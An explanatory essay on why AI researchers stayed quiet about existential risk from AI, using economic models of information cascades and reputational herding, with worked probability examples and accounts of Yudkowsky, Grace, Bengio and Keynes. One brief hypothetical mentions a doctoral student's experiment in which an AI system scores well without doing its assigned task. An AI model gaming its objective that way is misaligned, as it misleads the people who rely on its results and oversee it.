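# Information cascades and reputational herding as explanations of expert silence about AI risk

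## The silence to be explained

Information cascades and reputational herding are two explanations from economics of why people with different evidence end up acting alike. In an information cascade, people see what others have done, infer that the others had good reason for it, and do the same whatever their own evidence suggests. In reputational herding, people copy others despite trusting their own evidence, because a shared mistake damages a career less than one made alone.

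For years, AI researchers published little about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of control. Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the subject explicitly and at length. They suggested several reasons, including that computer science had no habit of writing about the harm its inventions might do, and that the idea had first reached the public as science fiction, which put some academics off. These reasons concern what researchers wrote, and a field can neglect a subject without anyone hiding their views. Some people make the stronger claim that many researchers were worried and didn't say so.

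### The fire alarm argument

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people hold back their concern until it is socially safe to show it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from acting against human interests.

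Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking the others, so everybody sees calm faces.

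Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm gets people out of a building even though it is poorer evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He explains this by common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm, because respectable people will always be able to argue that the latest advance means little. He thinks those who say they are too uncertain to act are mistaking a fear of looking foolish for uncertainty. As a check, he compares two cases. In both, you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but in the second, everyone else on Earth gives it the same chance and agrees on what to do about it. If acting feels much easier in the second case, your hesitation has little to do with when AGI will arrive. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* carried his closing warning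 that people who wait will act too late to help much, or not at all.

Yudkowsky's claims about researchers in particular rest largely on one anecdote. At a conference, he watched a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off, apart from two who kept quiet. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively answered. They named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and scores of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the speakers had not based their confident talk of decades on a forecast, and had been saying what the audience would approve of and what would damp down hype.

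That charge differs from cowardice, because a researcher who has never worked out a view has no worry to hide. Yudkowsky supports the charge with a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, and its combined forecast reached even odds after 121 years. Another group, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its forecast reached even odds after 44 years.

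A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay had a more mundane explanation. The respondents who said 121 years had first put dates on the automation of several specific jobs, and may have made each answer later than the last to be consistent. He still thought the gap showed that nobody had considered the question for five minutes. Another reader pointed out that a forecast can stay long for honest reasons. Someone waiting to roll a 1 on a twenty-sided die should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Experts who say "decades away" every year may therefore be giving their real opinion.

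In a long reply to the essay, Grace (2021) granted that fear of seeming fearful probably suppresses caution, but doubted the rest of its argument. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though a real fire alarm was ringing. In her view, people usually escape danger through accumulating evidence, escalating discussion, and a few individuals who raise the problem early and accept the embarrassment.

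She also noted that Darley and Latané preferred a somewhat different explanation of their result, that people don't see the smoke as dangerous at all when those around them are relaxed. The students who stayed reportedly said they had thought it probably wasn't smoke. They may have meant it, or they may have been saving face again.

### What does the silent expert believe?

The silence of AI researchers is ambiguous in the same way, because three researchers can nod along on the same panel for different reasons. One saw something alarming, noticed that colleagues she respected were not alarmed, and decided that she had been mistaken, so she is now sincerely calm. Another saw the same thing and is still alarmed, but says nothing because he fears the consequences of speaking. The third was never worried, either because he examined the arguments and found them weak or because he never gave them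 much thought.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, distinguished the first two of these people in general terms. People endorse a view partly because they learn from what others seem to believe, and partly because they distort what they say in public to stay acceptable. Kuran and Sunstein used these motives to explain how a belief gains strength as more people voice it, so the same motives can exaggerate a worry as well as suppress one.

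The explanations differ in what the silent expert privately believes. An anonymous questionnaire should reveal researchers who are hiding a worry. It will not distinguish those who gave up a worry from those who never had one, since both will truthfully report that they are calm. Telling them apart would require knowing what they thought earlier or what each would have concluded independently.

There is some testimony of hidden worry. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on extinction risk with more than 350 signatories. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Hendrycks had an interest in presenting the statement that way, and industry leaders are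 a small part of the field.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is a less clear-cut example. In 2023 he described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Before 2019 he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of very capable machines. He understood the argument intellectually but still believed AI research was on a good course, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. In retrospect, he says he was "somehow looking the other way". ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to revise his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and he began to speak out.

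The man in this account mostly resembles the expert who was sincerely unworried, and nothing in it describes him concealing a fear. But most of his field accepted the same arguments for calm, and he writes that it is painful for researchers to think that their life's work might be destructive. Memory also simplifies such things, so a researcher who hid a worry in 2019 and one who pushed it out of mind might tell the same story four years later.

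### How evidence moves a belief

We need a few terms from probability to say precisely what it means for an expert to be talked out of a worry. A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. A private signal is evidence that only that person has seen, such as an unpublished experiment. The posterior is the probability that the person gives to the claim after seeing the evidence, and Bayesian updating is the rule for getting from the prior to the posterior.

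Suppose a researcher thinks a certain kind of AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. She runs a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and it indicates danger. Among 100 such systems, 50 dangerous and 50 safe, the test would raise a warning for 35 of the dangerous ones and 15 of the safe ones. Since 35 of those 50 warnings would be correct, her estimate of the probability of danger should rise from 50% to 70%. If a second, independent test of the same quality then indicated safety, her estimate would return to 50%.

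Suppose that instead of a second test result, she has only the silence of a colleague who has run his own test. If she is sure that he would have spoken up after a warning, she can infer that his test indicated safety, and she should return to 50%. If he would have kept quiet whatever he found, she learns nothing from his silence and should stay at 70%. How much a rational person learns from other people's calm depends on why she thinks they are calm, and she can get that wrong. When some members of a field hide their worries, others can mistake their silence for evidence of safety and worry less.

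### A small chance of catastrophe

Fifty and seventy per cent are convenient numbers, but they poorly reflect what most worried experts believe. "AI is dangerous" suggests that disaster is likely, whereas far more experts think AI has a small chance of being catastrophic. Critch and Krueger quote a survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Critch and Krueger consider only extinction, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, and an expert might give quite different probabilities under the two definitions.

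Someone who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 5% can honestly tell a journalist that it almost certainly won't, and still be very concerned. Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that people in public debate keep missing this. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. For a threat to the whole species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk. By that standard, even a 0.5% chance is enormous.

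Evidence also seems weaker to someone who starts with a low estimate of the risk. If the researcher with the 70% test had begun at 5%, a warning would have raised her estimate only to about 11%, more than double but still low enough that she would expect things to turn out fine. If she went public, she would expect about an eight in nine chance that no disaster follows and people remember her as an alarmist. She would therefore have a strong incentive to stay silent even if she reasoned perfectly well.

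Habits of scientific caution also encourage silence. Bengio repeats Leo Szilard's recollection of a 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi was not copying anyone, and he had told Szilard his estimate. A scientist may avoid publicizing a small probability because he thinks that is what careful scientists do.

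### Four explanations

There are four main views of experts' silence about AI risk. One is that experts read each other's silence as evidence, so many who were worried at first concluded that they had been wrong. Another is that worried experts stayed worried but kept quiet to protect their reputations, because an error does less damage to a reputation when others have made it too. Others disagree with both and hold that most researchers were never worried, so they had little to keep quiet about. The fourth is that researchers improve their reputations by raising the alarm, in which case the warnings need explaining more than the silence does.

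People on each side of the AI debate already explain the other side's position by psychology or social pressure. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), six speakers attribute delay on AI safety to complacency, self-censorship or denial, and one attributes talk of extinction to male status anxiety. Roman Yampolskiy's catalogue of sceptical arguments, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), includes the claim that most leading researchers consider runaway machine intelligence exceedingly unlikely, and the suggestion that talk of risk could endanger research funding and lead to regulation. The second argument casts some doubt on the first, because a threat to funding gives worried researchers a reason to say nothing.

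By late 2026 the silence is partly in the past. Many researchers now speak openly, and the record can be checked for whether those with the most secure reputations did so first. *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, in The Next Web, recounts Bengio's warning to the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that machines could threaten humanity's existence within a decade. When he spoke at a major AI conference about deception and political misuse by future systems, a journalist there complained that he had passed over the harm chatbots and fake videos do now, according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*. This pattern of researchers speaking out is closer to the gradual escalation Grace expected than to a silence that lasts until the end, although Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might eventually become blatant enough to get people to speak.

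The causes of the earlier silence still affect how much weight to give to what experts say today. If researchers took one another's calm as evidence, their judgements were not independent, and those of researchers who are alarmed today may not be either. If they were hiding their worries, public statements from before 2023 understate how worried the field was, and some present statements probably still do. If they were not worried, the change since then reflects new evidence or arguments, which can be assessed on their merits. If expressing alarm brings attention and funding, the warnings of 2026 deserve some of the suspicion that others direct at the silence of 2017.

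## The view that experts read each other's silence as evidence

A field of careful people should notice a danger sooner than any one of them would alone, but it may not if each person takes the others' calm as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. That inference is often sensible, because colleagues know things that one doesn't. In 1992, economists showed that it can lead a whole group to the wrong conclusion even when every member reasons perfectly.

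*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) offers an explanation of why groups settle on the same behaviour for little reason and can abruptly drop it. One of its examples is a journal referee who can't judge a paper perfectly. If she learns that another journal has rejected the paper, she has some reason to think worse of it. If she rejects it too, the next referee has two rejections to weigh, and an early misjudgement can make a good paper very hard to publish.

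### How a cascade starts

In their model, people choose one after another between two actions, in an order that everyone knows. One action is right, and at the start each is equally likely to be. Each person has a private signal about which action is right, and all the signals are equally accurate. People can see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices. There is no reward for agreeing with others or penalty for disagreeing. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice is the same whatever her own signal shows.

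Suppose a field of experts has to judge whether the risk from AI is serious, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each expert has privately run a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They speak in turn, and each says either "worry" or "dismiss". An expert whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by her own test. Worrying and reassuring results cancel out one for one, so only the difference between their numbers matters.

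| Expert | What the expert has heard | Own test | Chance that the risk is serious | Says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Worrying | 70% | Worry |
| First | Nothing | Reassuring | 30% | Dismiss |
| Second | One dismissal | Worrying | 50% | Worry |
| Second | One dismissal | Reassuring | 16% | Dismiss |
| Third | Two dismissals | Worrying | 30% | Dismiss |
| Third | Two dismissals | Reassuring | 7% | Dismiss |

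The first expert has only her own test, so everyone who hears her knows what it showed. The second expert has her result and his own. If both are reassuring, he puts the chance that the risk is not serious at about 84%, or 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09). If hers is reassuring and his is worrying, he is back at even odds and says "worry". Either way, the rest of the field can tell what his test showed.

Now suppose that the first two experts both dismissed the risk, and that the third expert's test worried her. Her result cancels one of theirs, which leaves her 70% confident that the risk is not serious, so she dismisses it. The fourth expert knows that she would have done so whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her dismissal. He has the same two reassuring results plus his own test, and he dismisses the risk too, as does everyone after him. The thousandth expert has heard 999 dismissals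 but has only two test results to go on besides his own.

If the first two experts disagree, their results cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade starts once one side leads by two. Two successive tests agree 58% of the time, so on average fewer than four experts speak from their own evidence before a cascade begins. The chance that ten experts speak without starting one is about 1%.

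### How often the whole field is wrong

Suppose the risk is serious. The first two tests are then both worrying 49% of the time and both reassuring 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two tests. The field ends up dismissing the risk in 9 out of every 58 cases, or about 15.5% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the field, so ten thousand experts are as likely to make this mistake as fifty.

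Experts who voted without hearing one another would do far better. A majority vote among 11 of them would be wrong about 8% of the time, and among 101, less than once in 10,000. Together, the private tests contain enough evidence to settle the question, but almost none of it becomes public. The order of the results also matters, since two worrying tests followed by two reassuring ones leave everyone worried, while the reverse order leads everyone to dismiss the risk.

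The rule that experts with balanced evidence go by their own tests comes from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research. In the 1992 model, a person with balanced evidence tosses a coin instead. A second dismissal is then weaker evidence, because the speaker may have had a worrying result and dismissed the risk because of the toss, and the field ends up wrong about 25% of the time instead of 15.5%.

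The model has no built-in bias towards calm. If the risk is not serious, the field settles on worry 15.5% of the time, for the same reasons. If cascades are a reason to discount the calm of 2017, they could also explain some of the later alarm.

### Restaurants and share offers

Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). He imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each person also has a private signal. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first, so she also goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. Everyone else follows, although the signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

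If the second person had stuck to her own evidence and gone to B, the third would have known why and joined her, and so would everybody else. By doing what is best for herself instead, she keeps her evidence from everyone after her, a harm that Banerjee calls a herd externality. He shows that a large population can do better if the first few people can't see one another's choices.

Banerjee finds that a bonus for originality reduces this copying but doesn't end it, which suggests that academics can copy each other even though they get the most credit for being right first. A researcher with her own evidence holds out longer when there is a bonus, but once enough people have settled on one answer, she gives up the larger reward and joins them.

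In *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades*, Welch (1992) applies the same reasoning to investors who decide in turn whether to buy shares in a company going public. Early buyers attract later ones, so an offering quickly succeeds or fails. Welch adds that an underwriter may want to spread the selling over separate markets so that investors communicate less.

### A herd is not always a cascade

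A herd is a run of people who all act alike. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, trace the herds in economists' models to three sources. People may gain or lose directly from what others do, as in a bank run, they may be protecting a reputation, or they may be learning from one another. Only the last produces a cascade.

People can learn from one another and reach perfect agreement without a cascade. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe groups in which private signals vary in strength, with no upper limit. However long a consensus has lasted, the next person may have evidence strong enough to overturn it, so each person's choice always depends on their own signal. Such a group still ends up agreeing on the right answer.

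A hundred experts who all dismiss AI risk are a herd, but their agreement alone doesn't show that they are in a cascade, because each may have good evidence for dismissing it. In a cascade, the later experts would have dismissed the risk even if their own evidence had pointed the other way. A list of public statements can't establish that, because it doesn't show what the experts would have said if their evidence had been different.

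### Why a cascade breaks easily

A cascade's conclusion doesn't become better founded as more people join. Suppose a thousand experts have dismissed the risk, and someone then publishes a worrying result from a test only as accurate as each expert's own. The published result cancels one of the two reassuring results on which the thousand dismissals rest. The next expert starts from a 70% chance that the risk is not serious. If her own test is worrying, the odds become even, so she follows her test and says "worry". What the next speakers say will also depend on their private evidence, and so reveal it. If experts break ties by tossing a coin, as in the 1992 model, even a slightly less accurate published test would be enough to break the cascade.

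The field may still return to its old view. If the next expert's test is reassuring, dismissal is two signals ahead again and the cascade resumes. In this example, a single published warning leads the field to settle on worry about 59% of the time if the risk is serious, and about 5% of the time if the risk is not serious and the warning is a mistake. Repeated warnings work better than a single one. For a line of a thousand people whose signals are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that the group ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time with no public evidence and 98% of the time with an average of ten public signals along the way.

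They also considered what happens when people merely suspect that circumstances have changed. In their example, the signals are 90% accurate, and after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the right choice has switched. The group's behaviour then reverses more than 9% of the time, almost twice as often as the right choice does. By this reasoning, a modest piece of news, or a general sense that things might have changed, could cause a sudden swing in expert opinion on AI.

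Cascades are fragile, which distinguishes them from other causes of conformity. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people conform because they fear punishment, the conformity becomes sturdier as more people join in. A field that stayed calm through a long series of public warnings, each as informative as one expert's private evidence, would fit the cascade model badly. Yoshua Bengio's change of mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4 fits it better, but under most explanations of expert silence, evidence that strong would change a reasonable person's mind.

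This argument assumes that experts know how little evidence lies behind a thousand dismissals. An expert who mistook ten dismissals for ten independent tests would be more than 99.9% sure that the risk was not serious, and a single published warning would hardly change her mind. If experts overcounted in this way, their consensus that the risk is not serious would be more confident and harder to overturn than the 1992 model allows. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people reason like the experts in the example.

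### Leaders whose evidence is better

In the example, all the experts' tests are equally good. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a case where everyone knows that one person, whom they call a fashion leader, has better evidence than the rest. If that person chooses first, everyone follows her. Suppose the first expert's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If she dismisses the risk, a second expert with a worrying result will dismiss it too, because her evidence is slightly stronger than his. Later experts will do the same, so the whole field's conclusion rests on one test. If the risk is serious, the field will be wrong 29% of the time, compared with 15.5% when all the tests are equally good.

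The first expert's better evidence has made the field's judgement worse. If her test were slightly less accurate than the others', the second expert would follow his own result, and later experts could learn from both. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that everyone from the third person on would prefer the first person's evidence to be slightly less accurate than everyone else's rather than slightly more accurate.

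Bikhchandani and colleagues think it plausible that the best-informed tend to go first, since they have the least to gain by waiting to see what others do. Some courts deliberately reverse this order. Their 2021 survey mentions the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in inverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts that still do something similar. A better-informed expert who speaks late can also break a cascade, because she is more inclined to trust her own evidence than earlier speakers were to trust theirs. In their 1992 paper, they concede that real leaders are rarely as decisive as those in the model, and that a large but not total influence is more realistic.

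A cascade is harder to break when the leader's evidence is much better than everyone else's. A cascade behind a leader who is right 71% of the time is about as fragile as a cascade can be. If her test were right 90% of the time, it would take two published warnings of ordinary accuracy, rather than one, to make the others use their own results again.

In the model, the leader's evidence is better than the other experts'. In AI research, it is easy to see who has built successful systems but much harder to see who is good at judging the dangers of systems that don't yet exist. The 2021 survey allows that people may similarly follow a tennis star's choices outside tennis because success suggests good judgement in general. If experts believe that a leader's test is right 90% of the time when it is no better than their own, they will follow her and be wrong 30% of the time.

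### A newcomer among unworried seniors

A doctoral student might run an experiment in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the task it was set, and wonder what a far more capable system could do. The senior researchers she most respects are working to make systems more capable, and some of them publicly dismiss talk of extinction. She can see what they do and say, but not their evidence or reasoning. Because they have been in the field for decades, she assumes that a worry she had in her first year must have occurred to them long ago. She concludes that they must have an answer and goes back to her thesis.

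Bikhchandani and colleagues expect scientists to behave this way in general. Very few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and even physicists can't check the evidence for every major theory, so people have to rely on what others have concluded. Bikhchandani and colleagues infer that a theory's success will depend on the reputation of those who first argued for it.

The student's reasoning is good if the seniors have looked into the question. But each of them may, as a student, have drawn the same conclusion about someone else. In that case nobody has the answer, although everyone believes somebody does, and her calm will reassure the students who come after her. The panel Yudkowsky questioned may be an example.

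Tonsillectomy is a possible precedent from medicine. For decades, surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice, which a British medical committee described as a "routine prophylactic ritual". In 1938, the rate of the operation was half the national rate in some regions of England and three times the national rate in others, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues see this as the kind of arbitrary local agreement that cascades produce. But doctors who had trained together might also have shared a habit without any of them setting aside their own evidence.

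The student has a harder task than the experts in the example, who all had to speak, because she must interpret silence. If she overestimates how readily a worried senior expert would have spoken up, she will read too much into his silence, and the cascade will rest on even less evidence than two tests provide.

### Nobody is hiding anything

The experts in this model say what they believe. Based on her test alone, the third expert would put the chance that the risk is serious at 70%, but after listening to two colleagues she puts it at 30%. Anonymity or protection from ridicule and loss of funding would not change what she says, because she is not hiding any worry. It would help if the experts published their test results along with their verdicts, because each new result would add to the shared evidence, and a large enough field would almost certainly reach the right answer.

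She is still worried, though less than before. Colleagues in the same cascade whose tests were reassuring put the chance at about 7%. She and these colleagues would all give the same answer if asked only whether the risk was serious, but asking for probabilities would reveal two groups. If the risk were serious, about 70% of the later experts would answer 30% and the rest 7%. If it were not, those shares would be reversed. With many experts, the answers would show whether the risk was serious, even though nobody's public statement did.

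Most experts think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than even odds, but the same thing happens at lower probabilities. Suppose that everyone starts by giving catastrophe a 5% chance and says "worry" only if the chance then seems higher. An expert whose only evidence is a worrying test result would put it at about 11%, as before, and say "worry". If she had already heard two dismissals, the same result would leave her at about 2%, and she would dismiss the risk too.

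The result depends on how likely a catastrophe must be before the experts think it warrants worry. By Huw Price's aviation standard, a 2% risk is still far too high. Suppose that experts who start at 5% set their threshold at 0.5%. A single reassuring test would lower the first expert's estimate only to about 2%, so she would say "worry" whatever her test showed, and so would everyone after her. A cascade can therefore explain calm about a small chance of catastrophe only among experts who think a chance that small is no cause for alarm.

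## The view that worried experts keep quiet to protect their reputations

Unlike an expert in an information cascade, an expert protecting a reputation may give different answers in public and in private. John Maynard Keynes described the desire to protect a reputation twice in the 1930s, writing about bankers and investors.

Keynes wrote *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (first published in his *Essays in Persuasion*, 1931) just after Germany's banking crisis of July 1931, when falling prices were destroying the value of assets against which banks had lent. He complained that bankers had not seen the trouble coming and that some had even welcomed the fall in prices. A "sound" banker, he wrote, does not foresee danger and avoid it. When he is ruined, he is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way" along with his colleagues, so nobody can really blame him. Keynes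 added that bankers have to keep up an appearance of more than human respectability, and that a lifetime of this makes them "the most romantic and the least realistic of men". He evidently thought that people who keep up a pretence long enough come to believe it.

The better-known remark is Keynes's conclusion, in chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". He was explaining why professional investors don't correct the mistakes of amateurs. He argued that professionals do better by guessing what the market will think in three months than by working out what an investment will earn over its life. An investor who takes the long view will seem eccentric and rash to the committee, board or bank in charge of the money. If he succeeds, they will be even surer that he is rash,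 and if he fails in the short run, which is very likely, they will show him little mercy.

Keynes's remark about bankers means only that failing with others is better than failing alone. In his remark about investors, he made the much stronger claim that failing with others is better than succeeding alone. A committee that thinks less of an investor for succeeding seems merely unfair, and Keynes didn't explain why sensible people would judge an investor that way.

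### Why agreement makes an expert look able

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own valuable information because they care how the labour market rates them. Economists call this motive career concerns. The copying is rational for the managers, but society loses the information they ignore.

In the model set out in *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), some managers are able and the rest are not, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. Each manager has a private signal about whether an investment will pay. Able managers all see the same signal, while the others see unrelated noise. One manager decides, and a second sees that decision before making his own. Everyone then learns whether the investment was good, and observers use the decisions and the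 result to estimate how likely each manager is to be able, which is all the managers care about.

In this model, able people agree even when they are wrong, because some events are unpredictable and the best-informed people all miss them. An observer who sees a whole profession miss something may reasonably conclude that nobody could have predicted it. Scharfstein and Stein called this "sharing the blame."

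The same reasoning applies to experts who must say whether AI risk is serious. Suppose half of them are able. The able experts all see the same signal, which is right 60% of the time. The others are right half the time, independently of everyone else. The risk is as likely to be serious as not, and observers expect experts to report honestly. Among 400 pairs of experts, there will be about 100 in which both are able, 100 in which only the first is, 100 in which only the second is, and 100 in which neither is.

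The second expert is right and the first is wrong in 75 pairs. None of these pairs contains two able experts, because two able experts never disagree. Only the second expert is able in 30 of them, only the first in 20, and neither in 25. The second expert is therefore able in 40% of these pairs. Observers gave her a 50% chance of being able before she spoke, so her reputation falls even though she was right.

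The same counting gives the other figures in this table, which also covers a field whose able experts are right 80% of the time.

| Result for the second expert | Chance that she is able, if able experts are right 60% of the time | Chance that she is able, if able experts are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the first expert agreed | 62% | 65% |
| Wrong, and the first expert agreed | 57% | 46% |
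| Right alone | 40% | 53% |
| Wrong alone | 27% | 13% |

Suppose that able experts are right 60% of the time, that the first expert has dismissed the risk, and that the second has a worrying signal. The second expert considers the two signals equally reliable, so he thinks the risk is as likely to be serious as not. If he dismisses it too, observers will put the chance that he is able at 62% or 57%, depending on whether the risk proves serious, for an average of about 60%. If he reports his signal honestly, they will put it at 40% or 27%, for an average of 33%, so he dismisses the risk to protect his reputation.

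Observers who understand his incentives will expect him to copy the first expert, so they will learn nothing from his agreement and will still think he has a 50% chance of being able. But copying is still safer for him, because if he disagreed, they would infer that his signal contradicted the first expert's and lower their estimate to 33%.

The same reasoning applies equally to alarm. If the first expert had warned of the risk, a second expert with a reassuring signal would have warned of it too.

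### When Keynes was right

In this example, the banker's rule holds however accurate the able experts are, because being wrong together is better for a reputation than being wrong alone. The investor's rule holds only if able experts are wrong more than 25% of the time. At exactly 25%, an expert who is right alone and one who is wrong in company each have a 50% chance of being able. When able experts are wrong only 20% of the time, the expert who is right alone has a 53% chance of being able, compared with 46% for the one who is wrong in company.

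This suggests that Keynes's saying fits some subjects much better than others. An engineer who is alone in correctly predicting that a bridge will fall should gain from it, because good engineers are usually right about bridges and the colleagues who got it wrong have no excuse. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting catastrophes from machines that don't exist yet, so even the best AI researchers could often be wrong about them. By this reasoning, a lone warner who turned out to be right might be dismissed as lucky.

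Even when being right alone would improve his reputation, the second expert in the example still copies the first, because he doesn't know in advance which of them is right. When able experts are right 80% of the time, he can expect observers to put the chance that he is able at about 56% if he copies, and still only 33% if he honestly gives his own view.

The second expert is also hiding less than the usual picture of the frightened expert suggests. He thought the risk was 55% likely to be serious before the first expert spoke and 50% likely afterwards, so he is withholding real evidence but not a strong conviction. To explain the silence of researchers who were privately very worried, the model has to be extended to cases where the private evidence is stronger.

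### Copying when able experts don't think alike

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on able managers seeing related signals. A decade later, in a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000) showed that this was true only in the special case Scharfstein and Stein had assumed, where a manager learns nothing about her own ability from her signal. When the signals are symmetric, as in the example above, this case arises only if the two outcomes are exactly equally likely at the start.

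Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that the risk is not serious. Able experts are right 80% of the time, but their signals are now independent, so observers judge each expert only by whether he turned out to be right. An expert who was right has a 62% chance of being able, and one who was wrong has a 29% chance. The first expert reports a reassuring signal. The second has a worrying signal, which cancels out the first and returns his estimate to the original 60%. He can expect a 48% chance of being thought able if he dismisses the risk and a 42% chance if he warns of it, so he copies the first expert although there is no blame to share.

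Moreno de Barreda ends her account by asking whether this is really herding. The second expert does think the risk is probably not serious, so "dismiss" is his honest best guess. Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge that in this simple case, concern for reputation can lead people to act as they would in an information cascade. The two explanations predict different behavior when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A 40% chance that AI is seriously dangerous is a strong reason to warn people, but an expert who wants to be proved right will still dismiss the risk, because it is more likely not to be serious.

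They also show that with independent signals, a long enough line of experts is certain to start herding eventually, whatever the initial odds. They count this as a strength of the theory because reputation could then explain the finding that stock analysts tend to make the same errors, without assuming that some part of every company's returns is unpredictable.

### Experts who know that they are good

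The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model do not know whether they are able, which is rarely true of real experts. People who know something about their own ability have a reason to set themselves apart, and Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Brett Trueman's 1994 paper on stock analysts as an example. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, an able expert who is certain of her ability reports her signal truthfully if signals are independent, whatever the starting odds. A less able expert sometimes reports the more likely signal instead of his own.

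Most experts are somewhere in between. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate how confident an expert must be to contradict a colleague. If half of a field is able and able experts all see the same signal, she needs private evidence that her chance of being able is above two-thirds. If able experts see independent signals and are right 80% of the time, 55% is enough. Experts whose confidence falls between 55% and two-thirds stay quiet only because blame is shared. If seniority brings enough confidence to dissent, senior researchers should have spoken first, which can be checked against the record.

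Some evidence from finance suggests that more skilled people act more independently. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, found that mutual funds that followed the trades of other institutions earned over 2% less per year than funds that went against the crowd, and attributed the gap to differences in skill. Observers who know this have less reason to treat agreement as a sign of ability, and in some models experts benefit so much from standing out that they exaggerate their disagreements. But experts on AI catastrophe don't have a clear yearly measure of performance, as fund managers do.

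### Keeping quiet about proof

An information cascade ends when someone receives a private signal that settles the question, because that person will act on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that reputational herding can sometimes continue even then. In their example, some experts receive conclusive evidence, and two able experts always receive the same signal.

Suppose that the risk is serious and that each expert has a 50% chance of being able. There is a 30% chance that proof of the risk reaches the able experts, in which case all of them get it. Each of the others has a separate 20% chance of getting it. The first expert has dismissed the risk. The second has the proof, so he knows that the first is wrong and that everyone will find out. Observers will put the chance that he is able at 44% if he says the risk is serious and at 51% if he repeats the mistake.

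His disagreement proves that he and the first expert can't both be able, and having the proof is only weak evidence of his ability, because less able experts find it almost as often as able ones. This is an extreme case of Keynes's remark about investors, since the expert would rather be sure of failing with others than sure of succeeding alone. If the proof reached 60% of able experts and still only 20% of the others, he would do much better by revealing it, because he would be thought 67% likely to be able, compared with 43% if he stayed quiet.

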